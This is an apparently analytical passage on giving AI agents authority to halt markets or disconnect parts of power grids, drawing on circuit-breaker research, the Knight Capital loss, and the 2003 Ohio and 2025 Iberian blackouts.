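Critics of circuit breakers argue that a nearby threshold attracts prices towards it. Traders who would have spread their sales over the day sell at once because they fear being unable to sell during a halt, and their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. If it occurs, circuit breakers would cause some of the emergencies they are supposed to stop.

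*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough case that an approaching trading halt can push prices toward the threshold that triggers it. The paper compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker, so any difference must come from the breaker. Investors in the model can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they become less willing to hold shares as one approaches, and the price has to fall further before anyone will buy. Volatility rises sharply near the threshold, and the chance of reaching it grows at an increasing rate.

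Chen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in trades of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, large falls became more likely, and the increase in volatility accelerated. An advantage of this approach is that it uses many days when the market moved closer to a halt without reaching it. But a market close to the threshold has also fallen a long way, and falling markets tend to be volatile whether or not a halt is near. The data therefore fit the magnet effect but do not prove that fear of a halt was the cause.

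The Chinese episode allows a more direct comparison because the rule was introduced and withdrawn so quickly. Jian and colleagues divided trading in index futures into one-minute intervals and counted price jumps, meaning moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain. They found 13 jumps in 2,700 intervals (0.48%) in the ten trading days before the rule began, and 10 in 624 (1.60%) while it was in force. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold. They found no such pattern in a comparison period when the index fell just as far without the rule.

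That comparison period is the best part of the study because it partly answers the objection that falling markets are volatile anyway. The sample is still very small, and ten jumps in four trading days could reflect some other cause of alarm that week, although Jian and colleagues found no major economic news. They also tested for two other forms of the magnet effect near the threshold and found neither a growing tendency for prices to fall nor a rise in ordinary volatility. Another Chinese study, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), looked at stocks approaching their own price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the market index was within about 3% of the market-wide threshold, but only a small group of stocks reached their ceilings during the collapse.

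Other studies have found the opposite. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined trade sizes, volatility and standing orders shortly before individual stocks reached their daily limits. Trading calmed as prices neared the limit, more so for lower limits than for upper ones. But a price limit on one stock is less frightening than a halt of the whole market, because investors who hold that stock can still raise cash by selling something else.

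For the US, the MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that prices kept falling after each halt in March 2020 and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence about the 7% level, because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. It is a little stronger for the 13% level, because on 16 March the index came within a percentage point of a second halt and turned back. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the four halts. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so there was very little normal trading to observe. Both reports also come from organisations that run circuit breakers or represent those that do.

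The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold for a trading halt, but then stayed close to it on three of the four days when trading halted. Both sides of the debate over halts can cite this evidence.

The magnet effect is probably real when an ordinary bad day can trigger a halt, as in China in 2016, and weak or absent otherwise. The S&P 500 has fallen 7%, the first US halt threshold, within a day only 16 times since 1962. Chen similarly recommends wider thresholds in markets that normally move more. An AI agent that often halted trading would give traders the same reason to sell early that they had in China.

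### Stopping one firm

A market-wide halt is a clumsy response when a single firm is causing the trouble. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which a reused setting switched on. That function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier engineers had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled, so the function kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

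Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old function too. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and Knight accumulated positions worth several billion dollars.

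An automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the episode almost immediately, without requiring any information about servers or old code. Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the fault, when they could have stopped trading first and looked for the cause afterwards. A market-wide rule couldn't have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, and the index hardly moved.

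The SEC already had a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or their customers. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so customers can't loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule. Knight was the first firm penalised under the rule, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

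Rule 15c3-5 blocks bad orders before they reach the market. European law also covers orders that are already there. Article 12 of the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, known in the industry as RTS 6, requires trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can stop one program and leave the others running. Its compliance staff must at all times either have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does. Article 12 doesn't specify whether a person or a program decides to cancel.

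Cancelling a firm's open orders doesn't undo the trades it has already made. After Knight's trading stopped, it still had to sell its unwanted shares, which Goldman Sachs bought at a discount. A kill switch can also increase a firm's risk. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell futures of the same value to protect itself against a fall in the market. If someone presses the switch between the two trades, the firm holds the shares unprotected, and a 2% fall costs it $1 million. The safe state for a trading firm may therefore be one that allows orders that reduce its positions but blocks orders that enlarge them.

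The table shows who can use each kind of stop and what it does to open positions.

| Stop | Who or what starts it | Open positions |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt or single-stock pause | A fixed rule | Holders keep them and can't sell until trading reopens |
| Suspension by an exchange | The exchange, under its own rules | Holders keep them until the suspension ends |
| Suspension by the SEC | The SEC, for up to 10 days for one security, or up to 90 days for the whole market unless the President disapproves | Holders keep them until the suspension ends |
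| Order checks under Rule 15c3-5 | The broker's software | They stay open, and a badly designed check may also block orders that would close them |
| Kill functionality under RTS 6 | The trading firm | They stay open, but the firm's unexecuted orders disappear |

The market-wide halt affects the most people, and nobody has discretion over it. Exchanges and the SEC can halt trading at their own discretion, but they answer publicly for doing so, and firms can choose to stop their own trading. An AI agent with authority to halt a whole market would have both the widest reach and the most discretion. No switch in the table that acts within seconds has both.

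### What an agent could detect

A price threshold can trigger a halt whether prices fall because of panic or bad news. In March 2020 share prices fell because the pandemic was closing much of the economy, and the lower prices were arguably correct. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

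In a disorderly market, standing offers to buy may vanish, or a fund may trade far below the value of the shares it holds. Most of the selling may come from one firm or from programs repeating the same order. Jian and colleagues found that before the Chinese halts, demand for immediate trades rose sharply while the supply of standing orders hardly changed. A price threshold measures none of this, but an agent could combine these signs with news reports to judge whether a fall in prices has an explanation. However, people could then forge news to trigger a halt.

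For some of these signals, a better rule is enough. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, finds that triggering halts on volatility instead of price reduces the magnet effect. CME's software already checked for a cascade in 2010, and a simple limit would have saved Knight. The case for letting an agent trigger a halt is stronger when signals conflict, as on 24 August 2015, when pauses in individual securities were spreading and someone had to judge whether another pause would help.

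Even an agent that sees every order can't see why people are selling. *Circuit breakers and market runs* examines a model in which some investors sell because they need cash now and others because they fear that selling will be harder later. Halting trading helps when most of the selling comes from that fear, since those sales are wasteful if no shock follows, but it does harm when people need the cash. Whoever sets the rule may be unable to tell the two motives apart, so the best circuit breaker depends on how likely each is. An agent might estimate that probability better than the people who set a fixed rule, but it would rarely learn afterwards whether it had been right.

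### Halts that traders can't predict

When the threshold for a trading halt is published, traders may rush to trade before the market reaches it, which can push prices toward the threshold. This is called the magnet effect. An AI agent that weighs many signals before triggering a halt would be harder to anticipate, which might weaken the effect or make it worse.

Suppose a trader plans to sell later in the day. Selling now would mean accepting a price 0.5% lower, while being trapped by a halt would cost 3% on average, so selling early is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is more than 0.5/3, or about 17%. With a published threshold of a 7% fall, that chance is tiny when the market is down 3% and high when it is down 6.9%, so sellers rush together as the market nears the threshold. If an agent decides instead and traders can't tell when it will act, nobody rushes if they put the chance of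 a halt at 5% on any bad day, but at 25% everyone rushes as soon as the day looks bad.

Making halts unpredictable helps only if they are rare. The usual weighing of harms can lead to a low trip threshold, and an agent with one would halt trading too often for unpredictability to help. A rush to trade before a feared halt would also look like the start of a panic, which would raise the agent's estimate of the probability of an emergency and could cause the halt.

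Shorter halts reduce the incentive to sell before a halt begins. If the agent could impose only a one-minute pause, being trapped might cost a trader 0.3%, which is less than the 0.5% cost of selling early. Selling early would then not be worthwhile, however likely a halt was.

*Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, compares two exchanges that respond to a large price move by replacing normal trading with a short auction. Xetra, the German electronic exchange, keeps its thresholds for individual stocks secret, while the Madrid exchange publishes them. The study covers 3,271 of these interruptions between 2011 and 2015. In the 15 minutes after an interruption, volatility was 23% lower than before it on Xetra and 20% lower in Madrid, although some decline is normal after a peak. The gap between buying and selling prices widened on both exchanges, which made trading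 more expensive.

Secrecy made no measurable difference, possibly because the thresholds weren't really secret. Clapham and colleagues estimated them from past trades and checked the method against Madrid's published figures, where more than 81% of the estimates were within a quarter of a percentage point. Shorter interruptions seemed to work better (those on Frankfurt's Xetra lasted about two minutes and Madrid's about five), which fits the calculation above. But with only two exchanges, it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy or length from other differences between Frankfurt and Madrid.

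Traders would try to predict an agent's behaviour in the same way. If the agent ran on a commercial AI model, a trading firm could give the same model the same public data and ask whether it would halt the market. The firms best at this would sell before everyone else, so unpredictability would mostly hurt people who can't afford to study the agent. Traders might also find out how to provoke a halt that suits them.

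In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) worries that AI agents can learn how people think and react, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. He recommends simpler central bank rules, less deliberate ambiguity and markets that keep a human fallback. These recommendations concern central banks, but they also count against a halting agent that nobody can predict. Traders can plan for a circuit breaker if they know exactly what it will do.

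### Guardrails against faulty AI models

AI agents could also make a trading halt necessary. In *Agents of change*, a speech the Bank of England published on 30 June, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents which react alike to the same events could amplify swings in a market under stress. Breeden asked whether markets need a new guardrail, comparable to today's circuit breakers, that could restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models set off a "market meltdown". Breeden posed this as a question for research and didn't propose a design or suggest that an AI agent should operate the switch.

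There may still be time to work one out. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) that traders in November still thought agentic trading was far off, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

A guardrail of this kind would need information that the existing switches don't provide. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to know which of its algorithms sent an order, but doesn't require it to tell anyone which AI model the algorithm runs on. If fifty firms used the same faulty model, each could stop its own program, but an exchange couldn't easily identify all fifty, so its only quick option would be to halt trading for everyone. Stopping only the agents would also be risky, because some of them would be buyers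 and removing them could make prices fall faster.

*Project Logos* (2026), which Breeden's speech mentions, examines whether AI agents would react alike. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They are building a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money among investments. Researchers will compare the models' choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, whether stress amplifies the effect, and which interventions could change it.

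As of late August 2026, BIS had published the project's aims and planned outputs but no findings, and the aims don't include an agent that halts the market. Allocating a portfolio is also slower than the trading behind the Flash Crash, so the results may be more informative about shared opinions than about sudden collapses.

Early evidence from a different simulation suggests that the type of AI matters a lot. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund, where withdrawals by some can hurt those who stay. Investors trained by trial and error acted in step, but they withdrew too much when the fund might default, which made it more fragile. Investors based on language models held differing beliefs, so they were less coordinated and harder to predict. In a summary for the European Central Bank, Anand and colleagues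 (2026) conclude that financial stability may depend as much on the type of AI as on economic conditions. A guardrail that detects agents acting in step might catch trouble caused by investors trained by trial and error but miss trouble caused by those based on language models.

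## Protective relays and load shedding in power grids

A short circuit on a high-voltage power line can burn through conductors and wreck transformers, and nearby generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Engineers therefore aim to disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. A device called a *protective relay* does this without human involvement. It measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement passes a set limit.

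Protective relays have disconnected parts of power grids in emergencies for more than a century, and most of the time they work very well. But in the North American blackout of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025, relays that followed their settings helped bring down the grid.

### How a relay decides

The simplest relays measure only current. A short circuit draws far more current than customers normally do, and the larger the current, the sooner it does damage. Overcurrent relays therefore wait less when the current is higher. The most common curve, known as "standard inverse", is

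t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here *t* is the delay in seconds, *I* is the measured current and *Is* is the set current, above which the relay starts timing. TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales the delay. If the current is ten times the set current and TMS is 0.1, the fraction is 0.14/(10^0.02 − 1) = 0.14/0.0471, or about 2.97, and the relay trips after about 0.3 seconds.

| Current, as a multiple of the set current | Delay with TMS 0.1 | Delay with TMS 0.2 |
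|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 s | 14.7 s |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 5 | 0.43 s | 0.86 s |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 0.59 s |
| 20 | 0.23 s | 0.45 s |

The time multiplier lets relays work together without exchanging signals. Suppose power flows past relay A and then past relay B, which is closer to the customers. A short circuit beyond B sends the same current past both. If B has a TMS of 0.1 and A has 0.2, B trips after 0.3 seconds, the current stops, and A resets without tripping. Only the customers beyond B lose power. If B's breaker jams, A trips 0.3 seconds after B should have and ends the fault, but more customers lose power.

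On a high-voltage grid, current can reach a fault from both ends of a line, and the amount depends on which power stations are running, so current alone is a poor guide to where the fault is. A distance relay divides voltage by current to get the impedance. Each kilometre of line adds a roughly fixed impedance, so a lower value means a closer short circuit. Engineers usually give the relay three zones.

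| Zone | Typical reach | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 80–90% of the line | None added |
| 2 | The whole line and part of the next one | 0.3–0.5 s |
| 3 | Beyond the end of the next line | 1 s or more |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because a measurement error of a few per cent could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 has the longest reach and the longest delay because it is a backup for faults that other relays should have cleared but didn't.

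### Cutting off customers to save the grid

A different kind of relay protects the grid as a whole. When generation falls short of demand, the spinning machines in power stations make up the difference from their stored energy, which slows them down and lowers the grid's frequency. The initial rate of fall is

*f*₀ × *d* / (2*H*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *d* is the shortfall as a share of the running generators' capacity, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply that full capacity. On a 50-hertz grid with *H* = 4 seconds, a 10% shortfall lowers the frequency by about 0.6 hertz per second. It reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds if nothing else responds. Below about 48 hertz, power stations start to disconnect to protect their own turbines, which makes the shortfall worse.

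*Load shedding* relays prevent this by disconnecting some customers when the frequency falls to set levels. In Spain, pumps at hydroelectric storage plants disconnect at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz, and factories and households follow from 49 hertz, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account of the blackout. Each stage removes only part of the demand, and the next one acts only if the frequency keeps falling. The relays don't need to communicate because the frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid.

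The design assumes that removing demand helps. This is true when generation falls short, which is by far the most common reason for frequency to fall.

### Dependability and security

Engineers judge a relay by its *dependability*, which means tripping whenever it should, and its *security*, which means not tripping when it shouldn't. Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity.

Raising one usually lowers the other, because the measurements in an emergency overlap with those on a busy normal day. Suppose a distant short circuit on a line draws between 1,100 and 1,800 amperes, while customers' demand sometimes peaks at 1,300. No trip threshold perfectly separates the faults from the peaks. The table shows what might happen over 100 such faults and 100 peaks.

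| Set current | Faults missed | Peaks that cause a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 amperes | 0 | 30 |
| 1,200 amperes | 5 | 8 |
| 1,400 amperes | 20 | 0 |

A longer delay has a similar effect, since brief disturbances pass before the relay trips but real faults do damage for longer. The only way to improve both qualities at once is to measure something that separates faults from normal operation more clearly. Distance relays did this by measuring voltage as well as current. An AI agent that reads hundreds of measurements might separate them more clearly still, though there isn't much left to gain for ordinary short circuits.

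Engineers have traditionally favoured dependability, which makes sense under the threshold formula. High-voltage grids have spare lines, so disconnecting a healthy line usually harms nobody, whereas leaving a short circuit in place can destroy equipment. But a needless trip can do more harm when the grid is already short of lines. If three lines are out of service, losing a fourth may black out a region, and the relay on that fourth line still has the setting engineers chose for normal conditions.

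### How often relays get it wrong

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability rules for the continent's grids and collects reports of *misoperations*. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that the term covers a protection system that fails to trip, trips too slowly or trips when it shouldn't. NERC tracks a misoperation rate for several regions, including the one ReliabilityFirst oversees around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic coast.

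WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) lists 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the western region in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. In the central region, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, and Bernhagen expected a similar rate for 2025 (*Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*). ReliabilityFirst's region had 133 misoperations in 2024, down from 277 in 2016.

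Six of the 53 misoperations in the west were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, which is more than in a typical quarter. WECC treats failed and slow trips as more serious than needless ones because the fault lasts longer and more distant relays have to clear it.

So roughly 96% of relay operations in the west were correct, while only 9% of alarms were real in the earlier example of a fairly good detector. Relays do better mainly because a short circuit changes the current enormously. An agent looking for rarer and vaguer emergencies can't count on such a clear signal.

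The misoperation rate depends on the weather. ReliabilityFirst finds higher rates in autumn and winter, when fewer lightning strikes and fallen trees mean fewer correct trips, so misoperations make up a larger share of the total. A relay that trips needlessly twice a year therefore has a higher rate in a calm year than in a stormy one. Similarly, an agent that hardly ever faced a real emergency could have a misoperation rate of 100% after one needless trip.

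Incorrect settings caused 17 of the 53 western misoperations, relay failures caused 11, and "as-left" errors caused 10. As-left errors are mistakes that staff leave behind after maintenance or construction, such as an open test switch, a wiring error or settings entered in the wrong relay. In ReliabilityFirst's region, human error accounted for 39% of misoperations from 2020 to 2024 and equipment for 44%. The remaining 17% fell under "unknown" or "other", and ReliabilityFirst warns that the unexplained ones are likely to happen again because nobody has fixed their causes. NERC (2026) is preparing a detailed report on misoperations that will focus on incorrect settings and relay failures.

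Many of these errors would still happen with AI agents, because somebody would still have to wire the sensors, enter the limits and put the test switches back. In one 2024 case, an as-left error stopped a protection system from disconnecting a generator during a fault. An agent sending its trip command through the same faulty circuit could have failed in the same way.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Misoperation rates count each trip separately, but the worst blackouts result from combinations of trips. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines near Cleveland sagged into trees within about 35 minutes, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each contact caused a short circuit, and the relays correctly disconnected the lines. Their power shifted to the remaining lines, and smaller lines in the area began to fail.

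At 4:05:57 p.m., the Sammis–Star line, another 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio, disconnected even though it had no fault. Its current was very high and its voltage was low, so the relay calculated an impedance low enough to fall inside zone 3. The overload had produced readings like those of a distant short circuit.

For example, a 345-kilovolt line might have a rating of 2,000 amperes and a zone 3 reach of 80 ohms. At full voltage and 1,000 amperes, the impedance is about 199 ohms, far outside the zone. If the voltage falls to 90% and the current rises to 2,600 amperes, the impedance falls to about 69 ohms, so the relay starts timing and trips a second or two later. Real relays also use the phase angle between voltage and current to distinguish load from faults, but that works less well when the grid is short of reactive power, as northern Ohio was.

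When the Sammis–Star line tripped, its power shifted onto lines that couldn't carry it. Within about seven minutes, the collapse had spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, and some 50 million people had lost power. Other zone 3 relays sped up the collapse by disconnecting overloaded lines that had no fault. Each of those lines could have stayed in service for some minutes longer, since overloaded conductors take time to heat up and sag.

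The US and Canadian governments' joint investigation found that shedding about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts. The local utility's operators had about an hour between the first 345-kilovolt line failure and the loss of Sammis–Star. They didn't shed any load because their control room's alarm software had failed that afternoon and they didn't realise how serious the situation was.

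NERC's subsequent rule says that a line's relays must not trip at 150% of its highest seasonal rating, even with the voltage down to 85% and an unfavourable phase angle. Utilities can choose other tests in some circumstances. For the line in the example, the limit is 3,000 amperes at 293 kilovolts, or about 56 ohms, so a zone 3 reach of 80 ohms under those conditions would break the rule. With a reach below 56 ohms, the relay would not trip at 69 ohms, and operators would have time to reduce the load. The standard is now in its sixth version, PRC-023-6, and NERC (2026) lists a 2025 technical reference with example calculations to help utilities comply.

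The new rule reduced dependability somewhat, because a shorter reach covers fewer distant faults, but it made the whole grid more secure. It required no communication or learned judgement, since engineers could see from the 2003 failure which setting to change.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout started with high voltage, which is harder for relays to handle than a short circuit. Overcurrent and distance relays can trip in sequence because their measurements give some idea of where the fault is. A rising voltage affects a whole area, and disconnecting any one plant doesn't remove the cause. Red Eléctrica concluded that no coordination of overvoltage relays could confine such an event to one part of Spain's closely connected grid.

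By the time the first large plant disconnected, operators already had less margin to control the voltage. To calm the oscillations that began shortly after noon, they had connected more lines and reduced exports, and they had disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was swinging too low. These steps were sensible, but each left the voltage higher once the oscillations ended. Operators also asked a gas-fired power station to start up to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half.

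Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output instead of responding to the voltage. In the minute before the first large trip, big renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that this alone reduced absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power), which pushed the voltage up. The table combines timings from Red Eléctrica, ENTSO-E and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

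| Time | What disconnected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57.2 | A transformer near Granada, carrying 355 MW | Overvoltage on the plants' side of the transformer |
| 12:33:16.5 and 12:33:16.8 | Plants at two substations in Badajoz, 727 MW | Probably overvoltage inside the plants |
| 12:33:17.4 to 12:33:18.0 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces, 928 MW | Overvoltage in some cases, unknown in others |
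| From 12:33:19 | Storage pumps, then customers | Low frequency |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco | Low frequency |
| 12:33:21.5 | Alternating-current lines to France | Spain had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France | The Spanish grid had collapsed |

At the moment of the Granada trip, the voltage on the grid's side of the transformer was about 418 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. The relay measured the other side, where the voltage was too high. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer's adjustable winding was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. The plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, and after they disconnected, the grid voltage there rose to 424 kilovolts.

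Under Spanish rules, a plant connected to the 400-kilovolt grid must tolerate 440 kilovolts for at least an hour, and up to 480 kilovolts briefly. These are minimums, and a plant may stay connected for longer if its equipment can withstand the voltage. The investigators found at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Some of the plants that tripped without delay measured the voltage far from their connection point. In Seville, a relay at the plants' end of a line also sent a trip command to the grid's end, and 550 megawatts were lost at once.

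Some plants, though, tripped without breaking the rules, because the highest normal voltage was only slightly below the voltage at which they were allowed to disconnect. ENTSO-E lists that small gap among the causes of the blackout, alongside bad settings.

Blame for the blackout is disputed. Red Eléctrica, which has an interest in the outcome, calls several of the trips inappropriate and says conventional power stations failed to absorb the reactive power they were supposed to. Aelec, an association of Spanish utilities, blames Red Eléctrica for not having enough voltage control available, according to the Energy Institute. ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from countries the blackout did not affect, found a combination of causes and did not assign liability. The panel also could not explain some disconnections because records were missing, according to pv magazine.

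Load shedding then made the voltage problem worse. As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and the relays worked as designed, cutting off about 2,600 megawatts of storage pumps and 1,400 megawatts of large industrial customers, as well as smaller customers on local networks. But lightly loaded power lines produce more reactive power than they absorb, so removing demand raises the voltage. According to Red Eléctrica, the shedding spread the voltage problem into the northern half of the country. More plants disconnected, which lowered the frequency further and triggered more shedding.

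The grid might have collapsed even without load shedding. By 12:33:19, Spain had lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation and was falling out of step with France. Albustami and Taha, drawing on the final report, note that overvoltages were widespread before the shedding began. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report's finding that Spain would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia (the energy stored in spinning machines).

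The direct-current link to France posed the same problem, although it kept running. Operators had set it to carry a constant 1,000 megawatts out of Spain, which helped calm the oscillations. It kept exporting that power while Spain was cutting off customers for lack of supply. Reversing the flow would have eased the shortage, but suddenly reducing exports could have raised the voltage. An agent in charge of the link would have had to weigh these effects within about three seconds.

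Disconnecting the alternating-current lines to France was probably the right decision for everyone outside Iberia. France lost only about 7 megawatts of demand and one nuclear reactor, and its grid was then available to help restart Spain's. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Spain first drew on its links with France and Morocco, then on power stations that can start without outside power. Portugal began with two such stations. Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

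### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Customers can also disconnect from the grid without an order to do so. On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's relays cleared each one correctly in less than a tenth of a second, but each short circuit briefly lowered the voltage in the surrounding area.

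Data centres have backup power supplies that take over when the voltage dips. After three dips in a minute, many data centres stay on backup power until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand. This is sensible for one data centre, since a grid with three dips in a minute may be about to fail. But when dozens of data centres did this, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response* compares such a loss to a large nuclear plant suddenly starting up. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

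No relay on the grid malfunctioned, and probably no backup supply did either. Misoperation statistics wouldn't capture an event like this, because NERC collects them from registered companies and data centres aren't yet among them. The event was dangerous because the data centres all responded in the same way. AI agents built on the same model could create the same hazard if each had authority to disconnect one site, even if each made a reasonable decision for its owner.

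These events continued in 2025, when data centres reduced their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts twice and by more than 100 megawatts many other times, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted such losses. Another NERC publication, the *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), describes reductions and oscillations that happen within seconds and leave operators almost no time to respond.

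On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind and the third in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies. The companies should collect the settings of data centres' protection equipment, simulate what happens when many sites disconnect together, test new sites with voltage changes of 10% where possible, and install recorders. Their control rooms should also set up direct communication with data centres to send them instructions.

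Companies had to report by 3 August on what they had done in response to the alert, but NERC can't penalise them for doing nothing. For disconnections that data centres start themselves, NERC only asks grid companies to work with customers "where possible" on tolerating more faults. NERC has proposed registering large data centres as a new category of company, which would let it write binding rules for them. Until then, grid companies can set conditions for new connections, but those conditions don't automatically apply to data centres that are already connected.

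### What a wider view costs

In Ohio, Spain and Virginia, devices disconnected lines, plants or customers for reasons that made sense given their local measurements. An agent with data from the whole grid might have judged better, but those data take time to arrive. Control-room systems typically refresh every few seconds, so the disconnections in five Spanish provinces, which took about 0.6 seconds, could have happened between two refreshes. Faster instruments report many times a second, but Red Eléctrica had no such data from either of the Badajoz substations.

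The agent would also need to know the settings of relays that belong to hundreds of companies. Albustami and Taha developed a method that uses these settings to calculate which plants would disconnect after a given event. It estimates the voltage at each relay, not just on the main grid, and compares it with that relay's limit and delay. If the calculation predicts a chain of trips, the method searches for the cheapest quick change in reactive power that would prevent it. Where settings or measurements are missing, it uses ranges, and it identifies the plants for which the data don't support a safe verdict.

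In simulations, the method flagged every event that led to further trips within the relays' delay, and no plant it declared safe tripped in that time. One test used a model grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Spanish collapse. These results are encouraging, but the method needs good data. Modern Power Systems reports that the European investigators struggled to get such data from several Spanish generating companies and local network operators. A real control room would therefore probably start with many gaps. The method is conventional engineering software, not a learned agent, and its remedy is to adjust the voltage before any relay trips.

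Relays and agents could divide the work according to how much time there is to respond. A short circuit needs a response within a tenth of a second, so a local relay has to handle it. In Ohio, there was an hour in which a wider view of the grid could have helped. In Spain, voltage rose for minutes before the Granada trip at 12:32:57, and the next trip came 19 seconds later. The final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, found that only automatic voltage control could have limited the voltage rise in the last 38 seconds.

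Ohio therefore supports giving an agent shutdown authority better than Spain does. If harm is roughly proportional to the megawatts interrupted, needlessly shedding 1,500 megawatts would have done 1,500 units of harm, and a justified shedding would have prevented 61,800 minus 1,500. The trip threshold is then 1,500/61,800, or 2.4%. After three major lines had failed, a well-informed observer would surely have put the risk of a wider blackout above that. This calculation benefits from hindsight, since nobody knew that afternoon how far the collapse would spread or how much load shedding would stop it. Researchers now train agents on simulated grids to make such decisions.

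An agent would have helped only if it had kept working when the alarm software failed. An agent that relied on the alarms would have been as poorly informed as the operators. Reading the measurements directly might have avoided that, but the agent would then have depended on the communication network that carried them. ReliabilityFirst counts communication failures among the causes of relay misoperations, and every additional link adds another way to fail. The local relays would have to stay in place for times when the agent had no data.

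An agent could also change the relays' settings as conditions change, favouring security when the grid has few spare lines and dependability when it has many. That would address the weakness of settings chosen for an ordinary day, and the agent wouldn't have to respond within a fraction of a second. But incorrect settings were the largest cause of misoperations in the west, even though engineers changed them only occasionally. An agent that changed thousands of settings every hour would have far more chances to get one wrong, and a wrong setting can go unnoticed until the next fault.

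## Automatic isolation in computer networks

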